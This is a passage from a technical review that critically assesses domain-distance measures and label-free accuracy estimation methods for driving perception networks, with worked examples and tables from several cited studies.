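The distance appears to predict lost accuracy better when the eight results that remain after excluding the training sets are pooled. The larger distance then goes with the larger loss in 24 of the 28 comparisons, a correlation of 0.71. Most of this agreement comes from comparing distances below 1.5 dB, where the loss never exceeded 15 points, with distances above 8 dB, where it was at least 30. The distance may therefore work as a rough warning, but even for that the evidence is weak, since it comes from only three datasets and two copies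 of one network design.

The earth mover's distance also adds nothing here to the difference between the average PSNRs. Subtracting the average on BDD100K's validation images from the average on the Cityscapes training images gives 29.55 − 21.26 = 8.29 dB, which is the reported distance. In all eight cases the two numbers agree to within 0.01 dB, because the earth mover's distance equals the difference in means whenever one histogram is shifted to one side of the other. These results don't support the belief of Löhdefink and colleagues that their distance will generalise better than the average PSNR. They expect this because the distance uses the whole distribution and should be less sensitive to a few odd images.

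KITTI is far from Cityscapes by this measure, yet the network performs fairly well on it. Löhdefink and colleagues infer that rebuilding an image is more sensitive to domain shift than labelling it. This seems plausible, because an autoencoder has to reproduce every pixel, so a different camera or resolution matters a lot, whereas a labelling network only has to recognise what the image shows. KITTI and Cityscapes both show German streets, so their contents are probably more alike than their pixels.

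The accuracy figures have problems too. The losses are measured from the network's score on its own training images, so they include ordinary overfitting. Measured from its score on the Cityscapes validation images, the loss on KITTI is 15.6 points instead of 30.1. BDD100K is also harder than Cityscapes. A network trained on BDD100K scored only 49.0 on that dataset's validation images, 17.7 points below the Cityscapes network's score on the Cityscapes validation images. The Cityscapes network scored 40 points lower on BDD100K than on Cityscapes, so nearly half of that loss might remain even after training on BDD100K.

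### A threshold of twice the in-domain distance

Löhdefink and colleagues noticed that the ranking becomes unreliable at large distances, so they proposed a distance limit for using it. The limit is twice the distance between the training and validation images of the network's own domain. That gives 2 × 1.31 = 2.62 dB for Cityscapes and 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 dB for BDD100K. They classify anything beyond the limit as out of domain and say it always indicates a critical shift.

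For the network trained on BDD100K, this limit excludes KITTI, where the network lost 9.7 points, but not the Cityscapes validation images, where it lost 9.9. If a loss of 9.7 points is critical, the limit fails to exclude a slightly larger one.

The ranking is perfect within the limits, but this is not surprising because so few datasets remain. The Cityscapes limit leaves only the training set and its own validation set, which would be in the wrong order only if the network did better on validation images than on training images. The BDD100K limit leaves three datasets besides the training set, and three datasets fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The rule is also presented with the same results it explains, and it excludes every dataset that spoils the ranking, so it needs to be tested on other datasets.

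The limit also favors worse autoencoders. An autoencoder that overfits will rebuild its training images much better than its validation images, which increases the in-domain distance and so loosens the limit.

### SafeML and its replication

SafeML is a monitoring method that compares training data with data collected during operation, using several standard statistics, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distances. Its developers found that distance correlated with accuracy on simple benchmark data. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tried to repeat this result on driving images.

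Bergler and colleagues used nuImages, a relative of nuScenes with 93,000 annotated images. They cut out the labelled objects, sorted them into 23 classes and trained a classifier based on AlexNet. For each class, they calculated five distances between the training and test cut-outs and compared them with the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy averaged 91%, ranging from 76% for barriers to 98% for the best class. They report that distance and accuracy are correlated, showing the relationship in plots but giving no correlation coefficient. They conclude that a vehicle could use the method to detect changes in its surroundings early.

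The experiment can't support that conclusion because its training and test data come from a random split of one dataset, so it has no pairs of different domains. It compares easy and hard classes within one domain.

A correlation could easily arise without any domain shift. Bergler and colleagues note that barriers come in many types. A varied class is harder to learn, and two random samples from it also tend to lie further apart on a measure like Wasserstein distance. Rare classes could produce the same pattern, since small samples differ more by chance and a network has fewer examples to learn from. To test the method's intended use, a study would have to keep the class the same and change the domain, for example by comparing cars in Boston with cars in Singapore.

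SafeML also had no rule for deciding when a distance is too large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) sets the distance thresholds systematically and uses power analysis, a standard way to calculate how much data a statistical test needs, to decide how many images a monitor should collect. This makes the monitor better at detecting a difference of a given size, but not at determining whether that difference reduces accuracy.

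### A safe limit on brightness changes

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, first looked for the amount of shift that a driving network can tolerate, then tried to express it as a distance. Their networks steer a simulated car from small camera images, so the test covers a whole driving task and not just perception.

One study brightened or darkened recorded frames in 241 steps, from −120 to +120 on the 0 to 255 scale, and compared the networks' steering with that of the simulator's controller. A network could barely follow the correct steering at +80 and could no longer follow it at +120. The study took −40 to +40 as the safe range.

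They turned this into a distance by pairing random frames, shifting the second frame of each pair and measuring how much the two colour histograms overlapped. The overlap ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (identical histograms). They propose letting the network keep control while the overlap is above 0.40 and handing control to a person otherwise.

The paper lists measurements for 20 pairs, which are enough to check its rule. With a shift of 80 steps in either direction, the overlap never exceeds 0.38, so the rule catches all 40 of these cases. With a shift of 40 steps, which the paper treats as safe, the overlap falls below 0.40 in 14 of 40 cases and gets as low as 0.26. The car would hand over control needlessly in about a third of these safe cases. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because safe and unsafe shifts both produce values between 0.26 and 0.38. The paper's rule for KL divergence,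 which requires a value below 0.60, rejects 17 of the 40 safe cases.

Comparing single frames causes some of the false alarms, because two frames from the same track differ even when the brightness is unchanged. Comparing a frame with many training images at once would probably reduce them.

A more basic limitation is that the experiment changes brightness and then measures brightness, so a relationship between the two is unsurprising. Shuffling all the pixels in an image would leave its histogram unchanged and give an overlap of 1, even though the road would no longer be visible. The result therefore provides little evidence about fog, new cities or new cameras.

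### Simulated towns and real streets

The simulated-to-real gap is the accuracy a network loses when it is trained on simulated images and then used on real ones. A distance that reliably predicted this loss would be especially useful here, because developers can change a simulator much more easily than they can change real driving conditions.

In *IDDA*, Alberti, Tavera and colleagues (2020) used the CARLA simulator to create about a million labelled images with 105 combinations of town, weather and camera position. They embedded 500 images per domain with a classifier trained on ImageNet and reduced each embedding to 50 numbers. They then measured three distances between domains: the Euclidean and cosine distances between the average embeddings, and the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on how much the distributions of each feature overlap.

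The first experiment used only simulated data and changed one factor at a time. DeepLabv2 is an ordinary labelling network, while DISE also learns from unlabelled images of the target domain.

| Change | Euclidean | Cosine | Bhattacharyya | DeepLabv2 | DISE | DeepLabv2 trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car to jeep | 2.76 | 0.26 | 0.015 | 62.6 | 73.6 | 79.1 |
| Clear sunset to heavy rain at noon | 5.66 | 1.26 | 0.034 | 40.2 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
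| Town to countryside | 6.46 | 1.06 | 0.043 | 21.7 | 46.7 | 78.0 |

One strength of this comparison is that networks trained on the target score between 78 and 79 in all three cases, so the targets are equally hard and the losses come from unfamiliarity. The Euclidean and Bhattacharyya distances rank the three changes correctly, and the cosine distance swaps the last two. The order of difficulty is the same for all eight networks, but all eight were tested on the same three changes. That leaves only three data points, and a random ranking of them would be correct one time in six.

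The DISE results also show why testing one network isn't enough. When the weather changed, DeepLabv2 lost 38 points relative to training on the target, while DISE lost only 6. The Euclidean distance is 5.66 for both because it is computed with a third, separate network.

In the second experiment, Alberti and colleagues trained networks on two sets of simulated images and tested them on four real datasets: Cityscapes, BDD100K, Mapillary and A2D2, a German dataset from Audi. The "best case" training set shows towns at noon in clear weather, seen from a car. The "worst case" set shows rainy countryside, seen from a jeep and a bus. The table lists Euclidean distances and the mIoU of DeepLabv2.

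| Real dataset | Distance, best case | Distance, worst case | mIoU, best case | mIoU, worst case | mIoU, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.44 | 8.24 | 32.7 | 16.8 | 62.9 |
| BDD100K | 7.62 | 7.76 | 24.2 | 17.5 | 52.7 |
| Mapillary | 5.45 | 4.95 | 36.1 | 27.1 | 67.6 |
| A2D2 (13 classes) | 6.39 | 7.02 | 32.1 | 29.8 | 65.4 |

All five networks scored lower on every real dataset after training on the worst case, so a useful distance should be larger for the worst case. The Euclidean distance is larger on three of the four datasets, the cosine distance on two and the Bhattacharyya distance on one. The distances are therefore right in 6 of 12 comparisons, no better than chance.

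Another test is whether distance tracks the size of the loss, measured as how far DeepLabv2 falls short of the same design trained on the target. Leaving out A2D2, which uses fewer classes, there are six combinations of training set and real dataset. Across these, the Kendall correlation between distance and loss is 0.07 for Euclidean distance, −0.33 for cosine and −0.20 for Bhattacharyya. Six points are too few to show that the true correlation is zero, but they don't show that it is strong.

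The distances between domains track the results reasonably well inside the simulator but not in these comparisons with real data, although Alberti and colleagues describe the two as strictly related. One possible reason for the mismatch is that they used the first 500 images of each domain instead of a random sample, so the average embedding may not represent the whole dataset.

The researchers' own judgement did better than any of the three formulas. They picked the best and worst cases from weather, road type and camera height, and were right for every network and every dataset. So a developer with a few descriptive tags would have chosen the better training set each time, without any embeddings.

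### Scores for realism

Other researchers measure how realistic simulated data looks, and treat realism as a goal in itself. Yao, Han and colleagues (2025) propose a score called Style Embedding Distribution Discrepancy (SEDD) in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*. They object to judging simulated data by the accuracy of networks trained on it, because two datasets often don't label the same classes. They also want to separate style from content. Virtual KITTI, for instance, is a computer-generated copy of real KITTI scenes, so an ordinary embedding may place it close to KITTI just because the streets are the same.

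SEDD starts from the early layers of an image network, which respond mainly to texture and colour. It records which features tend to occur together, regardless of where they are in the image. A second network reduces this record to an embedding of 64 numbers. Yao and colleagues train the system to put images from real datasets close together and to push each simulated dataset away from them. They then compare datasets by the distance between average embeddings and by squared MMD.

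| Dataset | Distance between averages | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Cityscapes (real) | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| nuScenes (real, not in training) | 0.143 | 0.197 |
| SHIFT (simulated, not in training) | 0.210 | 0.275 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 (simulated) | 0.275 | 0.406 |
| Virtual KITTI (simulated) | 0.316 | 0.494 |

The system learned from labels marking which datasets were real, so its ability to separate KITTI from Virtual KITTI is unsurprising. The results for nuScenes and SHIFT are more informative because neither was in the training data. The ranking of Virtual KITTI 2, which has better graphics, ahead of the original is also more informative because the labels didn't indicate which version was better.

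Yao and colleagues say that SEDD agrees with human perception, but they collected no human ratings and instead compared it with the order of realism they expected. They also didn't compare it with the accuracy of any perception network, so how well SEDD predicts lost accuracy is unknown.

The two versions of the score can also rank images differently. For CARLA images altered to look like KITTI or Cityscapes, the distance between averages is smaller for the Cityscapes-style images (0.135 against 0.172), but squared MMD is smaller for the KITTI-style images (0.158 against 0.170). To choose between the two sets of images, a developer would need to know which version of the score better predicts a perception network's accuracy, and only a test with such a network could show that.

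Ignoring content is sensible when measuring graphics but risky when predicting accuracy. In Alberti and colleagues' countryside test, most networks labelled open ground beside the road as pavement, an error that better graphics wouldn't have corrected. The networks apparently made it because every road in their training towns had a pavement and buildings next to it.

Conversely, classifiers can lose accuracy on shifted images that people would see as equivalent to the originals. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used image generators to create datasets with shifts of different strengths. Accuracy dropped sharply on the shifted images, and training on artificially varied images did not prevent the loss.

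### Lidar scans of the same streets

Duc, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the domain gap*, removed differences in content by comparing real and simulated lidar scans of the same place. They used a real scan of central Ingolstadt, Germany, with about 100 million points, and a detailed 3D model that modellers had built by hand from that scan. They then drove a virtual car with a lidar through the model to produce a simulated scan of about the same size.

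Their score, DoGSS-PCL, runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst. It combines the distance between the two sets of points, the distance between points of the same class, and the overlap between classes when space is divided into half-metre cubes. The simulated scan scored 0.09. They then moved the whole scan by about a metre to check that the score responds to errors, and it rose to 0.73.

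Moving every point by just 10 cm already raised the measured domain gap to 0.51. This is strange because the move leaves all the shapes unchanged, so a network trained on the moved scan should be practically the same. The size of the jump is also hard to explain. A 10 cm move along one axis should leave about four fifths of the points in the same half-metre cube, but the class overlap fell from 29% to 3%.

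Duc and colleagues tested accuracy separately from the score. They trained two networks on mixtures of real and simulated points and tested them on real ones. KPConv, the better of the two, had these results:

| Simulated share of training points | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 45 | 45 | 46 | 39 | 29 |

Replacing half of the real points did not reduce accuracy, while replacing all of them reduced it by 16 percentage points. Vehicles account for about 6 of those 16. The simulated streets contained no vehicles, so the network never learned to recognise them, and its IoU for that class fell from 67% to zero. DoGSS-PCL could not have predicted this drop, because the version calculated in the study leaves out moving objects.

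All of the mixtures use the same simulated scan, which has only one score. Testing whether the score predicts accuracy would require several simulated scans of different quality, with a network trained on each.

The results for roofs suggest that the relationship between distance and lost accuracy might not be simple even then. A real lidar on a street captures little of the roofs, and KPConv trained only on real points reached an IoU of just 1% for them. Trained only on simulated points, it reached 66%. The simulated scan covers roofs more completely, and this difference from the real data improved the result.

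### The same course, driven four ways

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared the outcomes of simulated and real tests. They drove a model car around indoor tracks with obstacles in four ways: entirely in simulation, as a real car receiving simulated sensor data, as a real car receiving real sensor data with virtual objects added, and entirely in reality.

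The study used two driving systems. One is a neural network that was trained on real camera images and steers directly. The other has no learned perception and finds obstacles in lidar data with a fixed clustering rule. The table shows failed runs, meaning those where the vehicle collided or left the track.

| Course and system | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed sensors |
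|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the camera system failed every time it received simulated images, whether the car was real or virtual. This suggests that the images caused the failures, not the simulated physics. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real-world runs succeeded. The lidar system's real-world failures therefore came from perception errors that the simulator had not reproduced.

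They also calculated 12 measures of similarity between the artificial images and real ones, and the mixed images were closer to the real ones on all 12. On structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 and the mixed ones 0.93. Ranking the kinds of test by similarity therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how well they reproduced the real failures.

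With only two kinds of artificial image, though, any measure has an even chance of ordering them correctly. The result was also almost guaranteed, because most of a mixed image is a real photograph.

Simulation underestimated the camera system's performance on the hard course and overestimated it in the unfamiliar room. A large distance between simulated and real images is therefore a reason to distrust a simulated result, but a single distance doesn't show whether that result is too high or too low.

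### What a convincing test needs

| Study | Changes of domain with measured accuracy | Learned systems | Distance compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löhdefink and colleagues | 4, among three real datasets | 2, same design | mIoU |
| Bergler and colleagues | None | 1 | Accuracy by class |
| Sikar and Garcez | Brightness only | 2 | Steering error |
| Alberti and colleagues, simulated | 3 | 8 | mIoU |
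| Alberti and colleagues, simulated to real | 8 | 5 | mIoU |
| Yao and colleagues | None | None | Expected realism |
| Duc and colleagues | 1 simulated scan | 2 | Known displacement of the scan |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | 2 kinds of artificial image | 1 | Failed runs |

Most obviously, these studies need more domain pairs. If a study finds a correlation of 0.7 from eight independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.94. With 30 pairs, it runs from 0.45 to 0.85. Six datasets yield 30 pairs if researchers train on each and test on the other five, but these pairs aren't independent, because one unusual dataset, as KITTI may be, affects ten of them. Leaving out whole datasets one at a time is a safer way to calculate the uncertainty.

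Researchers should also fix the distance before they see the results. Suppose they try five embeddings with four formulas each, and test them on four target datasets. A useless distance has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking the four datasets perfectly by lost accuracy. If the 20 distances were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one did so. Real distances resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but it is still too high to ignore. Researchers can address this by choosing the embedding, the formula and any threshold on some datasets and then testing them on others.

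The test should include several networks with different designs and random seeds, because the spread in their accuracy losses at a given distance shows how precise any prediction could be. It should also include a network trained on each target for comparison, as in Alberti and colleagues' experiments.

A complicated distance also has to predict lost accuracy better than a simple one. For Löhdefink and colleagues' method, the simple distance is the difference in average PSNR. For simulated training data, it could be the number of matching tags for weather and road type. For the memorised streets that Poh and colleagues studied, it could be the number of metres to the nearest training drive, which already tracks how much a familiar place raises a driving score. Researchers should also report the error from predicting the same average accuracy loss for every new domain.

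Finally, the datasets should include cases where the distance is likely to predict lost accuracy poorly, such as harmless camera changes and rare types of vehicle. If all the distant datasets are also difficult, a measure that only detects a change of dataset will look like a good predictor.

Most of the data for such a test already exists. Cityscapes, BDD100K, KITTI and ACDC have compatible pixel labels, and ACDC alone covers four conditions. The test would mainly require computing time.

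## Estimating accuracy without labels in the new domain

Label-free accuracy estimation predicts a network's accuracy on new data that nobody has annotated. This is more useful than a domain distance because a developer can't tell from a distance of 8 dB or 0.7 how many pedestrians a network will miss. Anyone who later labels the data can check the prediction.

Most of these methods use the network's own outputs, which can reveal differences between networks that a distance calculated from the images alone misses. Researchers developed most of them for classifiers that give one answer per image and later adapted them to driving.

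### From a distance to an accuracy

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, turned a distance into a predicted accuracy in four steps:

1. Take labelled images from the training domain that the network wasn't trained on.
2. Make many altered copies of the whole set, for example with new backgrounds, rotation or different brightness. The labels still apply.
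3. For each copy, measure the network's accuracy and the Fréchet distance to the training set, using the network's own embeddings.
4. Fit a line to these points, and use it to convert the distance of a new dataset into an accuracy.

They made 1,600 altered sets from COCO photographs of 12 kinds of object and fitted the line to 1,000 of them. Accuracy fell steadily as distance increased, with a rank correlation of about −0.91. They also trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from the distance and the embeddings' mean and covariance. A third, much simpler method counts the images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7.

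| Real dataset | True accuracy | Line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

The line fails on Caltech, whose pictures show one prominent object on a plain background. They look unlike COCO, so the distance is large, but they are easy to classify. The neural network does better, with a typical error of 3.0 points. But always predicting the average of the three true accuracies would give the same typical error, so this test is little evidence that the network can predict accuracy.

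Counting the images above a confidence threshold gave the best accuracy estimates here, but only with the right threshold. Raising it to 0.9 increased the typical error from 1.5 to 7.0 points, and the 0.7 threshold was off by 18 points on handwritten and street-number digits.

A line fitted to artificial changes may also not hold for real ones. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested this with 12 ImageNet classifiers. They fitted lines on one group of artificial corruptions, then predicted accuracy on other corruptions and on natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. On the other corruptions, predictions from the Fréchet distance were off by 3.9 points on average, as good as any method they tried. On the natural shifts, they were worse than using the classifier's average confidence, which was off by 9.2 points. The proxy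 A-distance was hardly better than assuming no loss of accuracy. This test is more demanding than most on driving data, and it suggests that a distance calibrated on simulated fog may not work in a new city.

*CAME* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the distance with the network's score on recognising which altered images come from the same original, a task that needs no labels. Evaluation then no longer requires the training images, but the developer has to train the network on this extra task from the start.

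### Average confidence and its difference

A classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score is its confidence. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The average confidence of a calibrated classifier equals its accuracy, and calculating this average doesn't require labels.

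Deep networks are often overconfident, and usually more so on unfamiliar data. Developers can correct the confidence scores with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen on labelled data from the training domain. The correction often doesn't carry over to a new domain. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that average confidence after scaling differed from actual accuracy by 6.0 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet. The gap was 22 to 30 points when familiar classes contained kinds of object missing from training, a case comparable to meeting a new type of lorry in driving.

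Guillory and colleagues' remedy, difference of confidence, assumes that the network is overconfident by the same amount in both domains:

predicted accuracy = training-domain accuracy − (average confidence in the training domain − average confidence in the target domain).

Suppose a network classifies ten labelled images from the training domain and gets eight right. It also classifies ten unlabelled images from a new domain. Its confidence scores are:

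- Training domain: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55
- New domain: 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45

Average confidence is 0.862 in the training domain and 0.772 in the new domain. Average confidence alone therefore predicts an accuracy of 77% in the new domain. Difference of confidence subtracts the drop in average confidence from the training-domain accuracy of 80%, which gives 80 − (86.2 − 77.2) = 71%.

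In Guillory and colleagues' tests on natural shifts, the formula had an average error of 7.2 points. Fitting a line to the confidence difference on artificial corruptions reduced the error to 5.0 points. But on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong, accuracy fell by an average of 87 points. The prediction was off by 39 points because the networks' confidence didn't fall nearly enough.

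### A threshold learned from labelled data

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses the labelled data to choose the confidence threshold that Deng and Zheng had to guess. It sets the threshold so that the share of labelled images with confidence above it equals the network's accuracy on those images. The predicted accuracy in the new domain is the share of new images with confidence above the same threshold.

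In the example, the network got eight of the ten labelled images right, so eight scores must lie above the threshold. Any value between 0.70 and 0.80 works, such as 0.75. Six of the ten new scores exceed 0.75, so ATC predicts an accuracy of 60%.

The network may be wrong on some images above the threshold and right on some below it. If its two mistakes were at 0.95 and 0.55, one wrong answer would lie above the threshold and one right answer, at 0.70, would lie below it, so the two would cancel out. ATC is accurate in the new domain if wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it still cancel out there, which nobody can check without labels.

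With temperature scaling and a closely related confidence score, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 0.8 points on natural variants of ImageNet and 3.9 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When familiar classes contained new kinds of object, the error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, which was still lower than that of the other methods compared.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which a classifier relies partly on a shortcut. If only the shortcut becomes less reliable, ATC predicts the new accuracy correctly. If the most clear-cut examples disappear from the target domain, ATC overestimates accuracy. Fog could plausibly remove the most clear-cut examples of pedestrians.

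### Agreement between networks

Another approach compares several networks. For many domain shifts, plotting each network's accuracy in the new domain against its accuracy in the training domain gives points close to a straight line, but finding that line requires labels from the new domain. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement between pairs of networks, the share of images on which both give the same answer, often follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can use it to estimate the line for accuracy.

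The line is straight only after each percentage p is converted to Φ⁻¹(p), the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The simpler version of their method fits

Φ⁻¹(agreement in the new domain) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement in the training domain) + b

to all pairs of networks, then puts a network's training-domain accuracy into the same equation. Suppose the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, and a network is 90% accurate in the training domain. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, and 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.73, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 77%. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how far each network agrees with each of the others, and needs at least three networks.

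The next table compares its average error, in percentage points, with ATC's. R² measures how closely the agreements follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | R² of agreement | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| New photographs for ImageNet's classes | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
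| Cancer tissue | 0.23 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The main advantage of this method is that a developer can see when to distrust it. If the agreements don't lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. The check can fail, because networks trained on the same data could all learn the same shortcut and agree on the same wrong answers.

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, but Baek and colleagues found that versions saved during a single training run also work. Accuracy estimates from these versions were off by an average of 2.2 points on one shift and 3.6 on another.

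### Why detection is harder

A classifier labels every input, so each of its mistakes has a confidence score, but a detector that misses a pedestrian may produce no box and therefore no score to average.

Suppose ten pedestrians are in view, and a detector finds eight of them in clear weather with an average confidence of 0.9. In fog it finds only the nearest four, also with an average confidence of 0.9. Recall has halved from 80% to 40%, but average confidence, difference of confidence and ATC all predict no change. The number of boxes has halved too, but that could also happen because fewer people are present.

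Classification confidence is also a poor indicator of whether a box has the right size and position. For example, Wang and colleagues' lidar detectors found most cars in a new country but drew boxes of the wrong size, so their classification confidence could have been justified despite the sizing errors.

### Using the boxes a detector discards

Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes for each object, keep the most confident one and discard its neighbours, a step called non-maximum suppression. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use the proposals to estimate mAP. Their method, PCR, calculates two scores:

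- Consistency applies mainly to final boxes with low confidence. It compares each one with the smallest box that encloses all its overlapping proposals, and averages their IoU with a measure of how close their centres are. A high score goes with a low mAP.
- Reliability is the share of all proposals that belong to confident final boxes, with more weight on proposals that are themselves confident. A high score goes with a high mAP.

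Yoo and colleagues treat consistency as a bad sign when confidence stays low, because they take it to mean that the detector keeps predicting an object where there is none. A real but faint pedestrian might produce the same pattern, so the score depends on false alarms being more common.

A line converts the two scores into a predicted mAP, as in Deng and Zheng's method. The researchers fitted it on samples of 250 images from labelled datasets, altered with ten corruptions at five severities. They also fitted it on an older collection with stronger, less realistic alterations. Each time, they left one dataset out of the fit and predicted mAP on its unaltered images.

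The vehicle test has ten datasets, including BDD100K, Cityscapes and KITTI, and the pedestrian test has nine. Yoo and colleagues used RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, each with a convolutional and a transformer backbone. They trained the vehicle detectors on COCO and the pedestrian detectors on CrowdHuman. Box stability, the strongest earlier method for vehicles, measures how far the boxes move when some of the network's features are randomly switched off. The errors below are in mAP points, averaged over the four detectors and both collections of altered images.

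| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Box stability | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Simple confidence score | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Entropy of the scores | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| ATC | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Average confidence | 9.3 | 6.0 |

PCR is clearly the best of the six methods, but the comparison lacks the simplest baseline, which is to predict that a detector's score on each dataset will equal its average score on the other nine. The vehicle detectors' true scores range only from 25.5 to 44.4 mAP, and this baseline predicts them with an average error of 5.2 points. Every method except PCR does worse. PCR has a lower error (3.5) when fitted on the older alterations but a slightly higher one (5.7) when fitted on the corruptions, which Yoo and colleagues consider more realistic. Both PCR and the baseline use labels from the other nine datasets.

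One reason may be that a single line doesn't fit the whole range. Severe corruption pushes mAP close to zero, where the two scores behave differently. Leaving out altered sets with an mAP below 5 reduced PCR's error from 5.7 to 5.2, about the same as the guess. A warning would be most useful on the tenth of the images where the detectors did worst, but PCR was off by 13.1 points there, and box stability by 13.9. A line fitted only on very low scores reduced PCR's error on those images to 5.6, but a developer would have to suspect that the detector was failing before choosing that line.

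When detectors had to find several classes at once, PCR's lead over box stability almost disappeared (7.8 against 8.0). Neither of PCR's scores is defined for an image without boxes, and a pedestrian for whom the detector produces no proposals doesn't affect them.

### When a network finds no lanes

Lane detection networks often output no lanes for an image. The network may have missed every lane, or it may be right because the road has no markings. *LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can tell these cases apart by also using the image.

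LanePerf combines a CLIP embedding of the whole image with the lane network's features, averaged over the lanes it found. If the lane network found no lanes, a learned default vector replaces the average. A small network then predicts the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Training this small network requires labelled data only from the training domain.

The researchers tested the estimation method on OpenLane, a dataset whose recordings are tagged by scene, weather and time of day. They trained separate versions of the lane network CLRNet on residential areas, clear weather and daytime, and tested each version on the other conditions. They treated each recording of about 200 consecutive frames as a small dataset with its own F1 score. For comparison, they adapted five existing methods, which predict a score of zero when the network detects no lanes in a recording.

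| Method | Average error in F1 | Rank correlation with true F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LanePerf | 0.117 | 0.727 |
| Average confidence | 0.130 | 0.669 |
| Fréchet distance between lane features | 0.168 | 0.628 |
| Difference of confidence | 0.176 | 0.669 |
| ATC | 0.183 | 0.635 |
| Energy, a score from the raw outputs | 0.213 | 0.559 |

Difference of confidence and ATC do worse here than average confidence, the method they were meant to improve on. Wu and colleagues think they overfit to the training domain because they are calibrated on it. The formulas also suit accuracy better than F1, because F1 depends on missed lanes, which have no confidence score.

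LanePerf is modestly more accurate than average confidence overall, but average confidence has the smaller error on highways and at night. An error of 0.117 is large compared with the effects a developer wants to detect, such as the drop in CLRNet's F1 from 0.61 in clear weather to 0.47 in rain. Averaging over many recordings would help if some estimates are too high and others too low. All six methods had large errors in parking lots, where LanePerf's was 0.188.

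The default vector seems to help. In one example, the car is turning and neither the labels nor the network's output contains any lanes. Average confidence predicts a score of zero, while LanePerf's estimate is much closer to the true score.

### Accuracy within groups of conditions

Another way round the missing scores is to measure the miss rate on labelled data, separately for each group of conditions, and then adjust for how common each group is in the new domain. This is importance weighting applied to groups of objects. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, used it for pedestrian detection:

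predicted miss rate = the sum over groups of (share of pedestrians in the group in the new domain) × (miss rate measured in the group).

Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians by day and 50% at night. In the test data, 90% of pedestrians appear by day, so overall recall is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. In a new domain where 40% appear by day, predicted recall is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

If the test data contains no night images, it gives only a range for recall in the new domain, from 32% to 92%, as with the missing snow in the importance-weighting example. Ignoring the missing group gives an estimate of 80%. O'Brien and colleagues assume that the detector misses everyone in an untested group, which gives 32%.

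The prediction can also fail when every group is present, because the method assumes that performance within each group stays the same. If the test data's night images show lit city streets and the new domain has unlit country roads, where the detector finds only 30% of pedestrians, true recall is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50% instead of the predicted 62%.

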